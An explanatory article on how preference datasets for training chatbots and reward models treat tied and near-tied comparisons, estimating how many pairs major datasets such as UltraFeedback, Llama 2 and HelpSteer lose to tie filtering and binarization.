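# Discarding tied comparisons from language-model preference data

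## Preference pairs, reward models and what counts as a tie

Developers train chatbots partly on preferences. People, or a language model standing in for them, compare two responses to the same request and record which is better, and training then makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Some comparisons produce no winner, because the judge finds the two responses equally good or equally bad, or because several judges disagree. Dataset builders usually delete these comparisons, often along with those where the winner was only slightly better. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe this practice as common and apparently wasteful, since somebody paid for the judgments.

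### From a comparison to a score

A preference dataset consists of prompts, two responses to each prompt, and a judge's verdict on each pair. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected a small dataset of this kind to study whether people like a chatbot's answers better when it remembers things about them. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, a language model wrote one answer with access to notes about the person and one without. The participant read the two side by side and could call either one "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or rate them as roughly equal. After quality checks, 821 judgments from 87 people remained. Participants preferred one answer in 673 of these, and the other 148 (18%) were ties.

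Larger projects often collect rankings and split them into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs.

A reward model turns these verdicts into scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer, the one that predicts words, has made way for a layer that outputs a single number r for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for contests between two players. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Write d for the reward margin, the score of response A minus the score of response B. Then

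P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference counts: adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. The margin is also the logarithm of the odds, so a margin of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1.

Fitting the model means adjusting it until the recorded verdicts become as probable as possible. For each pair the training procedure computes

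loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

and changes the model's parameters so as to lower the average.

| Margin of winner over loser | Predicted chance that the winner wins | Loss | Upward push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column gives the slope of the loss, which sets how strongly one example pushes the two scores apart. The push weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero. The loss also doesn't account for how much better the winner was. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the most common practice is to reduce graded verdicts to one chosen and one rejected response (binarization). "Slightly better" and "much better" then become identical training examples.

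Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is β log(π/π_ref), where π is its probability under the model being trained, π_ref is its probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.) If β is 0.1 and the model has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the margin is 0.14 and the predicted preference is about 53%.

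### Why the loss has no slot for a tie

The loss above needs a winner and a loser, so it cannot use a tied comparison unless someone changes the label or the loss. For example, InstructGPT's labelling interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but its published loss is defined over pairs in which one response is preferred.

The probability model also assigns no probability to a verdict of "equal", because the chance that A wins and the chance that B wins always add up to 100%. When the margin is zero, the model predicts that judges who must choose will split evenly, but not that they will call the responses equal. A pair that every reader finds interchangeable and a pair that divides readers evenly into opposed camps would both have a margin of zero. Extensions of the model published in 1967 and 1970 give ties their own probability.

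The missing slot in the loss, at least, is a convention about data format. It was absent from the work that brought preference learning into deep reinforcement learning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. A judge could prefer either clip, mark them as equally good, or report being unable to compare them. The label was a number μ, the share of preference that goes to the first clip, and the loss was

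loss = −[μ log σ(d) + (1 − μ) log σ(−d)]

When μ is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary winner-and-loser loss. Setting μ to ½, a soft label, accommodates ties. The loss on a tie is lowest at a margin of zero, where it is 0.69, and rises to 0.72 at a margin of 0.5 and 1.13 at a margin of 2. Training on a tie therefore moves the two scores together, whichever is higher. Training on a pair with a named winner always raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, which narrows the gap only while the model still scores the loser higher. Christiano and colleagues remarked in a footnote that ties still give the reward predictor significant information, provided they are not too common. That condition makes sense because a model that gives every response the same score would fit a dataset of nothing but ties.

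### How a tie gets onto the record

A tie is a comparison recorded as showing no preference. Ties can arise in several ways and do not all mean the same thing.

Often the judge can choose a tie directly. A scale with an odd number of points has a middle, and Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, has offered a tie option. How often judges use such an option presumably depends on their instructions. InstructGPT's interface encouraged ties, but under the guidelines in *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual model, annotators were to use tie labels sparingly and only if they really could not decide.

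Tie labels also differ in what they cover. The Aya guidelines had separate options for "both good" and "both bad", while *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) counted both as ties, along with comparisons in which the votes were evenly split. A loss that depends only on score differences treats two excellent answers the same way as two useless ones. But a judge's inability to compare two answers is not evidence that they are equal. Christiano and colleagues accordingly kept the "equally good" verdicts and left the "unable to compare" ones out of their database. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "tie" for equally good responses and a single other label for pairs that are both wrong or that the annotator cannot judge reliably.

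In some datasets, the judge rates each response separately and the builder treats the higher-rated one as the winner, so equal ratings produce a tie. In UltraFeedback, a large dataset with ratings from GPT-4, *TODO* (2024) found identical quality scores in 17.0% of pairs.

Equal ratings are rather weak evidence of equal quality, because rating scales are coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each of two responses on a five-point scale and then choose between them. When choosing directly, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with tied helpfulness ratings.

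Ties can also arise when no annotator recorded one. Wang and colleagues sent each pair to three to five annotators, who answered on a scale from −3 to 3 that had no zero. The team then averaged the three most similar verdicts and rounded to the nearest whole number. The result was 0 for 22% of the pairs. The team also removed pairs whose three verdicts lay more than two points apart. After that check, the average could round to zero only if two annotators called one response "slightly better" and the third said the same of the other, so a majority vote would have produced a winner in every such pair.

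In other cases the judges hold strong and opposite views. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual verdicts in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They excluded pairs on which annotators had recorded only ties or slight preferences. Annotators still disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% and 15% of all pairs respectively, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. The team read samples by hand and found that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Such verdicts can average near zero even though nobody was indifferent, and readers can't tell strong disagreement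 from indifference if a dataset publishes only the average.

AI judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so evaluators commonly run the judge twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the two verdicts conflict (*From Generation to Judgment*, 2024). In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges with no "equal" option reversed their verdict after a swap in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. Such a conflict does not always mean that the responses are evenly matched. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tried the rule on the adversarial pairs of LLMBar, a test for AI judges, and accuracy dropped by 3 to 13 percentage points because the rule threw away correct verdicts on clear-cut cases.

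### Near-ties, clear pairs and forced choices

In a near-tie, one response wins by a small margin, meaning that the judge marks it "slightly better" or the two scores are close. A clear pair has a definite winner and is kept when the data is filtered. The dataset builder chooses the cutoff between the two.

Near-ties may be less reliable than clear preferences. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". The gap is in the expected direction, but with so few cases it could be due to chance. The team therefore fitted its model only to clear preferences, which left 291 of the 821 judgments.

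Researchers use "tie" loosely. Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and ranked them with an automatic quality score. They paired the best with the worst to get clear pairs, and paired the two closest in score to get what they call tied pairs. These still have a nominal winner, the translation with the higher score, so they are near-ties.

A forced choice is a labelling design with no tie option. Wang and colleagues chose it to discourage annotators from avoiding a decision and to make them look harder at small differences. Their finding about equal ratings gives some support to this reasoning. Lambert describes an eight-point scale in early work on language models that also ruled out ties, since a scale with an even number of points has no midpoint.

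When two responses are equally good, a judge who must name a winner has to choose on something other than quality, and after binarization the result looks like any other win. For AI judges, the reversals after a swap suggest that they often choose by position. Human judges may do so too. Annotators for Wang and colleagues preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the gap was especially marked among "slightly better" verdicts (18.5% against 14.8%). The team gives two possible explanations, position bias and a stronger model having written more of the second responses.

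### What a dataset builder can do with a tie

Faced with a recorded tie, a builder can delete it, assign it a winner, or keep it as a tie.

A deleted pair contributes nothing to the loss. The trained model will still give the two responses a margin, but that margin depends entirely on what the model learned from other pairs.

A tied pair can be used with the ordinary loss if it is assigned a winner. If a fair coin picks the winner, half of the ties push margins up and half push them down, and over many examples the average loss is the same as with a 50% label. A rule that favours longer responses, or the first one shown, would instead teach the model the same bias.

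Keeping ties requires a loss that can use them, either through a soft label of 0.5 or through a model that gives ties their own probability. *RENEW* (2026), which learns simulated puzzle environments from preferences, excludes ties by default and also tests the 0.5 label. It found no consistent difference between the two, though its puzzles are very different from chatbot responses.

Deleting ties is the usual choice for language models. Judging this practice requires knowing how many comparisons are lost, what kind they are, and how their absence affects the trained model, which has to score near-equal responses in use whether or not it saw ties in training. Ties are not a random sample of comparisons. In Chatbot Arena data, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties became rarer as the gap between two chatbots widened, with a median tie rate of 21.1% among closely matched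 chatbots.

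## How the main datasets remove ties, and how many pairs they lose

Developers handle ties differently across the main preference datasets. Some delete only the comparisons in which the judge saw no difference, others also delete weak preferences, and at least one project kept its ties and trained on them. The rule is usually easy to find, but the number of pairs removed is not, because developers tend to report how many comparisons they trained on but not how many they collected. In a few cases, other published figures allow an estimate of the number removed, or at least a bound on it.

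### InstructGPT dropped its ties and WebGPT kept them

OpenAI dropped the tied pairs from InstructGPT's rankings but didn't publish how many there were. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine ranked responses. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the total including ties must have been between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million.

Dropping a tie from a ranking loses less information than dropping one from a dataset of single pairs. Suppose a labeler ranks response C first, A and B joint second, and D last. Dropping the tie removes only one of the six possible pairs, A and B. The other five still train the reward model to score A and B below C and above D, which limits how far apart the scores of A and B should be. If the labeler had compared only A and B, dropping the tie would have removed both responses from training.

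OpenAI had handled ties differently in an earlier project. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. Labelers compared two answers to the same question and rated one as better, worse or equally good overall. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained its final reward models on about 16,000 of them and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. It kept ties in the training data as soft labels of 50%, so it lost no pairs to ties. Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu worked on both WebGPT and InstructGPT, so the two rules did not come from separate groups of researchers.

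Nakano and colleagues also kept ties when they measured results, counting each as half a win. On this measure, their best model's answers beat those of human demonstrators 56% of the time and the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Leaving ties out changes the result more when one side is clearly ahead. If 20% of the comparisons had been ties in both cases, for example, leaving them out would have raised the 56% to 57.5% and the 69% to almost 74%.

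### Anthropic removed the weakest preferences as well

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes data that Anthropic published in 2022 from crowdworkers who held conversations with its models. At each turn, the worker saw two possible responses. Workers chose the more helpful and honest one in the helpfulness task, and the more harmful one in the red-teaming task, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour. The interface also let them indicate how strong their preference was.

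Anthropic included a comparison only if the worker's preference was stronger than the weakest level available, which excluded slight preferences as well as ties. It then ignored preference strength and counted every remaining comparison as a win of equal weight.

The published counts all describe the data after filtering:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
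|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained on the feedback and updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | none |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Anthropic did not report how many comparisons it had before filtering, so the number lost is unknown. The filtered data still included some comparisons that were hard to judge. When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 comparisons from it, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was harder than the rest, because their reward model also scored several points lower on it.

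A much smaller dataset gives some idea of how many pairs such a rule can remove. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also kept only clear preferences, and it found that 47% of judgments were near-ties and 18% were ties, so most of the discarded judgments did express a preference. But the share depends heavily on the scale. That study offered only two strengths of preference, and people will probably choose the weaker of two strengths more often than the lowest step of a finer scale, so Anthropic may have lost a much smaller share.

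### Llama 2 kept its near-ties and Llama 3 discarded them

Annotators for Meta's Llama 2 wrote a prompt and chose the better of two responses from different model variants, with no option to call a tie. They then rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last rating is close to a tie, since annotators who were unsure still had to choose a response. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way, in 14 weekly batches covering helpfulness and safety.

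Meta seems to have trained the Llama 2 reward models on all four preference levels. The loss included a fixed margin for each level, which required a larger difference in reward for stronger preferences. Meta set this margin to zero for "negligibly better / unsure", and it would have had no reason to choose a value for that level if it had deleted those pairs. Meta didn't use DPO for Llama 2, so it had no separate rule for DPO. It used the reward models to select among sampled responses and as the reward in reinforcement learning.

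Meta's rule for Llama 3 was much stricter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators again had four levels: significantly better, better, slightly better and marginally better. Meta trained only on pairs in the top two levels and discarded "samples with similar responses", which in context appears to mean pairs in the lower two levels rather than pairs with similar wording. It applied the same cut to reward modelling and DPO. The only difference between the two stages' data was that the reward model used all the preference data available at the time, while DPO mainly used the latest batches.

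*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* introduces the reward-model filter with the words "Following Llama 2". This probably means that Meta followed Llama 2 in using all of its preference data, and added the filter for Llama 3. It could also mean that Llama 2 had discarded similar responses too, but that is unlikely because Llama 2 used a zero margin for the weakest preference level.

Meta also asked Llama 3's annotators to improve the winning response, either by editing it themselves or by prompting the model to revise it. Some samples therefore contain three responses, ranked edited above chosen above rejected. Annotators rated the strength of their preference only between the chosen and rejected responses, not between the edited and chosen ones, which might be very close after a light edit. So the training data may still contain some pairs of near-equal responses, although in these the winner is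 at least a deliberate improvement.

Meta did not publish the total number of comparisons for Llama 3, before or after filtering. It broke them down by subject (82% general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, 5% multilingual) but not by preference strength. For Llama 2, it charted the strength ratings for each batch but did not provide a table of them.

Llama 2's accuracy figures do allow a rough bound on what the Llama 3 rule would have removed. Meta tested a helpfulness reward model, trained without the margin term, on held-out comparisons at each level:

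| Annotator's rating | Model agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% |
| Better | 66.9% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% |
| All test pairs | 62.5% |

The overall figure is lower than the plain average of the four levels, which is 65.1%, so it must reflect how many pairs each level contained. Write s for the share of pairs in the top two levels. The model was right on at least 66.9% of those and on at least 54.5% of the others. Therefore

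62.5 ≥ 66.9 s + 54.5 (1 − s)

and s can be at most about 0.65. At least 35% of the helpfulness test pairs must have been in the lower two levels. The same calculation with the safety model's results on the safety test set gives at least 56%.

If the training data resembled the test data, the Llama 3 rule would have removed at least half a million of Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons. That is more than a third of the data, much more than the phrase "samples with similar responses" suggests. The real number would probably have been higher, because the test set gives too little weight to the later batches, which had the most near-ties. Meta held out the same number of test pairs from every batch, even though the batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The share of weak ratings also rose sharply over time, as the models improved and annotators found it harder to choose between two good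 answers. These estimates apply to Llama 2's data and don't measure how many comparisons Llama 3 lost.

### UltraFeedback loses about 11% of its pairs to equal scores

UltraFeedback is the best-documented case, because readers can calculate how many pairs it could have contained. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 63,967 prompts and four responses to each, from models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 was given all four responses to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each response's score was the average of its four ratings.

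Four responses form six pairs, so the dataset could yield 63,967 × 6 = 383,802 comparisons. Cui and colleagues list 340,025. The same number appears in Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, who explain that they counted all possible comparisons except those with the same score or ranking. The loss is therefore

383,802 − 340,025 = 43,777 pairs, or 11.4%

The training method supports this explanation. Cui and colleagues used the difference between the two scores as a margin term, rescaled to be above 0 and at most 1. A pair with equal scores would have had a margin of 0, which that range excludes.

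This filter removes exact ties but keeps near-ties. Each score is the average of four whole-number ratings, so scores come in quarter-point steps and only 17 are possible. If two responses differ by one point on a single aspect, their scores differ by a quarter point, and the pair stays in the dataset with a definite winner. Averaging can also create ties. If one response is rated a point higher on truthfulness, a point lower on helpfulness and the same on the other two aspects, the scores are equal even though GPT-4 rated the responses differently.

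As with InstructGPT's rankings, a tied response usually still appears in other pairs. A prompt drops out only if all four of its responses have the same score. This may be why Dong and colleagues list 63,591 prompts for UltraFeedback, 376 fewer than the full set, though deduplication or other cleaning could also explain the difference.

The 11.4%, or 44,000 ties, is lower than the 17.0% reported in *TODO*, which would be about 65,000. The difference may be partly because UltraFeedback contains two kinds of score. Besides the four aspect ratings, GPT-4 gave each response an overall rating while critiquing it, one response at a time. The example of a tied pair in *TODO*, taken from a binarized version of the dataset, has a score of 8.5 for both responses. An average of ratings from 1 to 5 can't reach 8.5, so the score is most likely the overall rating. But *TODO* describes its own quality score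 as a weighted combination of several aspects, so it remains unclear which score it used. The number of ties in UltraFeedback depends on which score the builder uses, so two teams that both remove ties can end up with different data.

### Reducing UltraFeedback to one pair per prompt costs far more

Most people who train on UltraFeedback do not use the 340,025 pairs. They use a binarized version, which has one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt. The losses from the two steps are of very different sizes:

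| Step | Pairs left | Pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| All possible pairs | 383,802 | |
| Remove equal scores | 340,025 | 43,777 |
| Keep one pair per prompt | 63,591 | 276,434 |

Binarization removes about six times as many pairs as the tie filter does. The last row assumes that every prompt with at least one untied pair contributes one pair. A reader comparing the size of a binarized dataset with the number of judgments behind it could easily blame ties for a loss that comes mostly from binarization.

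Unlike the pairs removed in the first step, every pair removed in the second had a winner that the ordinary loss function could have used. Much of the information in those pairs was redundant, since all six comparisons among four responses come from the same four scores. Even so, binarization completely discards two of the four responses to each prompt. In the full dataset, the model can still learn how tied responses compare with the other responses to the same prompt. After binarization, if the one remaining pair is a tie, there are no other comparisons to learn from.

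Such ties do occur in the most widely used binarization, by H4, a team at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. H4 built it for Zephyr, a chatbot that Dong and colleagues credit with making DPO popular among open-source developers. It takes the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three, so both can have the same score. If the scores are 8.5, 8.5, 7 and 6, one of the two best responses becomes the chosen one, and the other has a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected one.

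*TODO* found equal scores in 12.1% of the pairs in the H4 version, so the scores do not support the choice of winner in those pairs. In one of them, the tied pair mentioned above, the prompt asks what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both responses answer ballet and describe de Valois as a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet in London. They differ only in the order of the facts and in the line "Confidence: 95%", which ends the response marked as chosen. Training on this pair pushes a model slightly towards adding confidence figures, although GPT-4 gave both responses the same score.

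Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, produced a different binarization of the same responses. It ranked them by their mean rating across the aspects and removed pairs with equal ratings. The two versions differ in both the score that determines the winner and the treatment of ties, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of removing ties.

Binarized versions can also shrink because builders remove prompts that overlap with benchmarks, since training on test questions inflates a model's test results. Cui and colleagues searched for overlaps with several test sets and removed 48 contaminated samples before arriving at the 63,967 prompts. They did not check every benchmark and advised users to check their own. They also deliberately included questions from TruthfulQA, which many developers use to test truthfulness. A builder who later takes those questions out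 removes whole prompts, however far apart the responses' scores are. Anyone measuring the loss from ties has to count these prompts separately.

### Mixtures inherit the rules of their sources

Developers often combine several public datasets, each with its own rule for ties. Dong and colleagues combined ten into the RLHFlow mixture. For datasets with several responses per prompt, they formed every pair except those with equal scores or ranks. For datasets with numerical scores, they also excluded pairs with small margins, because such preferences tend to be noisy. They also removed low-quality samples, such as conversations with empty turns or incorrect labels.

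Together, these filters removed roughly 10% of the data. The ten datasets in the final mixture total 848,965 pairs, so if the 10% refers to pairs, about 94,000 were removed. Dong and colleagues do not report how many of these were ties, near-ties or faulty samples. The near-tie rule seems to have had no effect on UltraFeedback, which makes up 40% of the mixture. Their count for it is 340,025, the same as when only pairs with equal scores are removed. Perhaps no pair fell below their cutoff, or they counted the pairs before applying it.

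Their counts also allow estimates for two of the smaller sources. CodeUltraFeedback applies the UltraFeedback method to programming questions, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. If it also has four responses per prompt, its 9,938 prompts could form 59,628 pairs. The mixture contains 50,156, so the loss would be 16%, somewhat more than for UltraFeedback itself. The original HelpSteer dataset has up to four responses per prompt, each with human ratings from 0 to 4. Its 8,592 prompts could form at most 51,552 pairs, and 37,131 remain. The loss is at most 28%, since some prompts started with fewer than four responses.

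Other sources, most clearly Anthropic's data, had lost their close comparisons before they were added to the mixture. Cui and colleagues, who trained on all of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, count 118,263, which matches the 118,000 that Anthropic reported after filtering, so the public release appears to contain only the filtered data. Nobody outside Anthropic can restore the weak preferences or measure how many there were, and every project that uses the dataset also inherits Anthropic's threshold.

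UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems, has no ties to remove because its builders paired correct solution steps with incorrect ones. Two correct solutions to a problem never form a pair, even if one is much clearer than the other. The result is the same as if the builders had collected every comparison and discarded those between equally correct answers.

The Stanford SHP dataset uses Reddit votes instead of a judge's verdict. Each example pairs two comments on the same post, and the one that more users preferred counts as the winner. Both Cui and colleagues and Dong and colleagues kept only pairs in which one comment's score was more than twice the other's, and took at most five pairs per post. A pair with scores of 30 and 20 would therefore be dropped. The two teams describe the same rule, but one reports 198,556 pairs and the other 93,301. Neither explains the difference, so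 the rule as described is evidently not enough to reproduce the same dataset.

Cui and colleagues list 19,578 pairs in WebGPT's comparison dataset, but Meta counted only 13,333 in the mixture for Llama 2. Meta may have dropped the ties, which OpenAI had kept as 50% labels, because its training loss needs a winner. If ties explain the whole gap, they made up 32% of the comparisons. Meta did not give a reason for the gap, and it could also have set some pairs aside for testing.

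### HelpSteer3 loses about 10%

HelpSteer3, a more recent preference dataset from NVIDIA, records each verdict as a signed score, where 0 means that neither response won. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade team (2025) removed the zeros, which cut the data from about 40,000 pairs to 36,000. This is one of the few cases where a developer's own figures give the loss from removing ties alone. The 10% loss is close to UltraFeedback's 11% and less than half the 22% share of zeros in the earlier HelpSteer2 preference data.

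### Rules and counts compared

The table gives the number of pairs before and after each filter. "Not published" means that the developer gave no figure and none can be calculated from other published numbers.

| Dataset | How judges recorded preferences | What happens to ties and near-ties | Pairs before | Pairs after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses, ties allowed | Ties dropped | 200,000 to 1.2 million (estimate) | Not published | Not published |
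| WebGPT | Better, worse or equally good | Ties kept as 50% labels | 21,500 | 21,500, of which 16,000 for training | None |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | Choice plus strength | Weakest level dropped | Not published | 162,000 | Not published |
| Llama 2 | Forced choice, four strengths | All levels apparently kept | 1,418,091 | 1,418,091 | Apparently none |
| Llama 3 | Choice, four strengths | Lower two levels dropped | Not published | Not published | Not published; at least 35% if applied to Llama 2's helpfulness test pairs |
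| UltraFeedback, all pairs | Average of four ratings from 1 to 5 | Equal scores dropped | 383,802 | 340,025 | 11.4% |
| UltraFeedback, H4 version | Highest score against a random other response | Ties kept with a forced winner (12.1% of pairs) | 383,802 | One per prompt, about 64,000 | About 83%, all from binarization |
| UltraFeedback, Argilla version | Mean rating | Equal ratings dropped | 383,802 | At most one per prompt | At least 83%, nearly all from binarization |
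| RLHFlow mixture | Varies by source | Equal scores and small margins dropped | About 943,000 (estimate) | 848,965 | About 10%, including faulty samples |
| HelpSteer3, as used for Nemotron-Cascade | Signed score | Scores of 0 dropped | 40,000 | 36,000 | 10% |

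## Which comparisons the filters remove

Some kinds of comparison produce ties much more often than others, so filtering out ties changes the mix of comparisons in a dataset. Deleting one comparison in ten at random would lose some precision but otherwise leave the dataset much the same. The best evidence on which kinds of comparison tie most often comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site exists to rank chatbots, not train them, but its public logs include ties as well as wins and contain well over a million votes.

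### Closely matched and closely related models

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Wilson Lee examined 34 Arena model pairs, each with at least 200 decisive votes, meaning votes that named a winner. Lee defined a pair's margin as the stronger model's share of decisive votes minus one half, so a model that wins 60% of them has a margin of 0.1. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among pairs with a margin of 0.1 or less. The correlation between tie rate and margin across all pairs was −0.575.

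Each of these margins is a win rate minus one half. It compares two chatbots over many prompts, whereas a reward margin compares two responses to one prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win-rate margin of 0.1 corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4.

Lee dropped ties from the main analysis to create the best case for telling two models apart. Lee then checked how much this choice mattered using the 10th percentile of the margins, the value that a tenth of the pairs fall below.

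| Treatment of ties | 10th-percentile margin |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.133 |
| Give half a vote to each model | 0.105 |
| Count them against the model listed first ("pessimistic") | 0.093 |

If a share t of the votes are ties, counting each tie as half a vote for each model multiplies the margin by 1 − t compared with dropping ties. At a tie rate of 21%, a margin of 0.133 falls to 0.105. Dropping ties therefore makes two models look further apart than half-votes do, and the exaggeration is proportionally largest where ties are most common. The number of votes an evaluator thinks are necessary to tell the models apart grows with the inverse square of the margin, so it is about 60% higher at 0.105 than at 0.133. The pessimistic treatment is harder to interpret because it shrinks a margin only if the first-listed model is ahead.

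The exact values are uncertain. In Lee's main results, the same percentile is 0.082 with ties dropped (95% interval 0.057 to 0.186), and the paper does not explain why this differs from 0.133. The 21.1% tie rate is also rough, because only six of the 34 pairs had margins of 0.1 or less.

A larger analysis found a much weaker link between closeness and ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, sorted 106,000 Arena votes by the difference between the two models' ratings. Draws were about equally common whatever the difference, except in the most uneven tenth of matches, where they were 4% to 11% less likely. The two results may be compatible, because Lee's sample had many lopsided pairs (in the median pair, the stronger model won 82% of decisive votes) and ties may become rare only in matches like those. Draws also made up 30–40% of the votes in Tang and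 colleagues' data, which suggests that they counted "both are bad" as a draw, and that verdict may have little to do with how closely two models are matched.

Similarity between the answers also seems to matter. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found ties in 44% of votes between two versions of one model, 43% of votes between two sizes from the same generation, and 35% of votes between unrelated models. Most of this difference remained when they compared pairs of models with similar score gaps. Models that worded their answers more alike also tied more often (correlation 0.36 to 0.43).

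When voters did choose between related models, their choices were more one-sided than the models' scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other opponents implied 60.3%. Dropping ties between related models therefore removes more votes than usual, and the remaining votes are unusually one-sided for the models' scores. Preference datasets often pair two samples from the same model, the closest match possible. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that reward models may have the same problem, but this can't be tested with Arena data.

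### Two good answers

Tang and colleagues argue that a draw depends more on the prompt than on the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 Arena prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity. This is consistent with many draws being between two correct answers. For example, almost any chatbot can name the capital of Peru, and one correct answer is unlikely to be much better than another.

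They also tested whether draws help to rate the models. They updated ratings vote by vote under four rating systems, with and without the draws, and predicted each vote before using it. Leaving draws out of the updates improved the predictions by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%, even though the predicted votes still included draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

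That is a reasonable argument for ignoring draws on a leaderboard, but it doesn't carry over well to reward models. A leaderboard gives each chatbot one score for all prompts, and a tie on an easy prompt is weak evidence about general ability. A reward model scores a particular response to a particular prompt, so a developer who deletes the same tie loses direct evidence that the two responses deserve similar scores, however much they differ in length or style.

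### Two bad answers

A voter who chooses "both are bad" is judging the answers' quality, not calling them equal, but evaluators often merge these votes with ties. *CoArena* (2026), which describes an arena for computer-using agents, records "both unacceptable" as a separate label for this reason, but then treats it as a tie when calculating ratings. Votes of "both are bad" remain common with recent models. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports on an arena that ran for four days at the COLM 2026 conference and online. Of the 1,291 votes that passed its quality checks, 159 (12%) were ties and 129 (10%) were "both are bad".

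Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. About 19% of the votes were ties and 17% were "both are bad". For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed level. After ruling out several changes in the prompts and the website as causes, they concluded that voters had become harder to satisfy as better models appeared.

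The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes that would have named a winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a voter who rejects both answers whenever the better one falls below some standard. If two answers have qualities of 1 and 3, a voter with a standard of 2 picks the second, but a voter with a standard of 4 rejects both, although the difference in quality is the same. Deleting these votes removes some comparisons in which one answer was better, and it removes more of them as voters become more demanding.

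Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have a similar option, "neither response is valid", for pairs so poor that choosing a winner seems pointless. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a single such vote removes the pair, even if every other annotator named a winner. These deletions are presumably most common for prompts that the models handled badly, where examples of a poor answer beating a worse one could still be useful.

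### Disagreement that averages to zero

HelpSteer3 follows the same procedure as HelpSteer2, so a score of zero in either dataset means that annotators split two to one over a slight difference. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues first removed the 10% of pairs whose verdicts varied widely, and then the pairs that scored zero, which were 22% of the rest.

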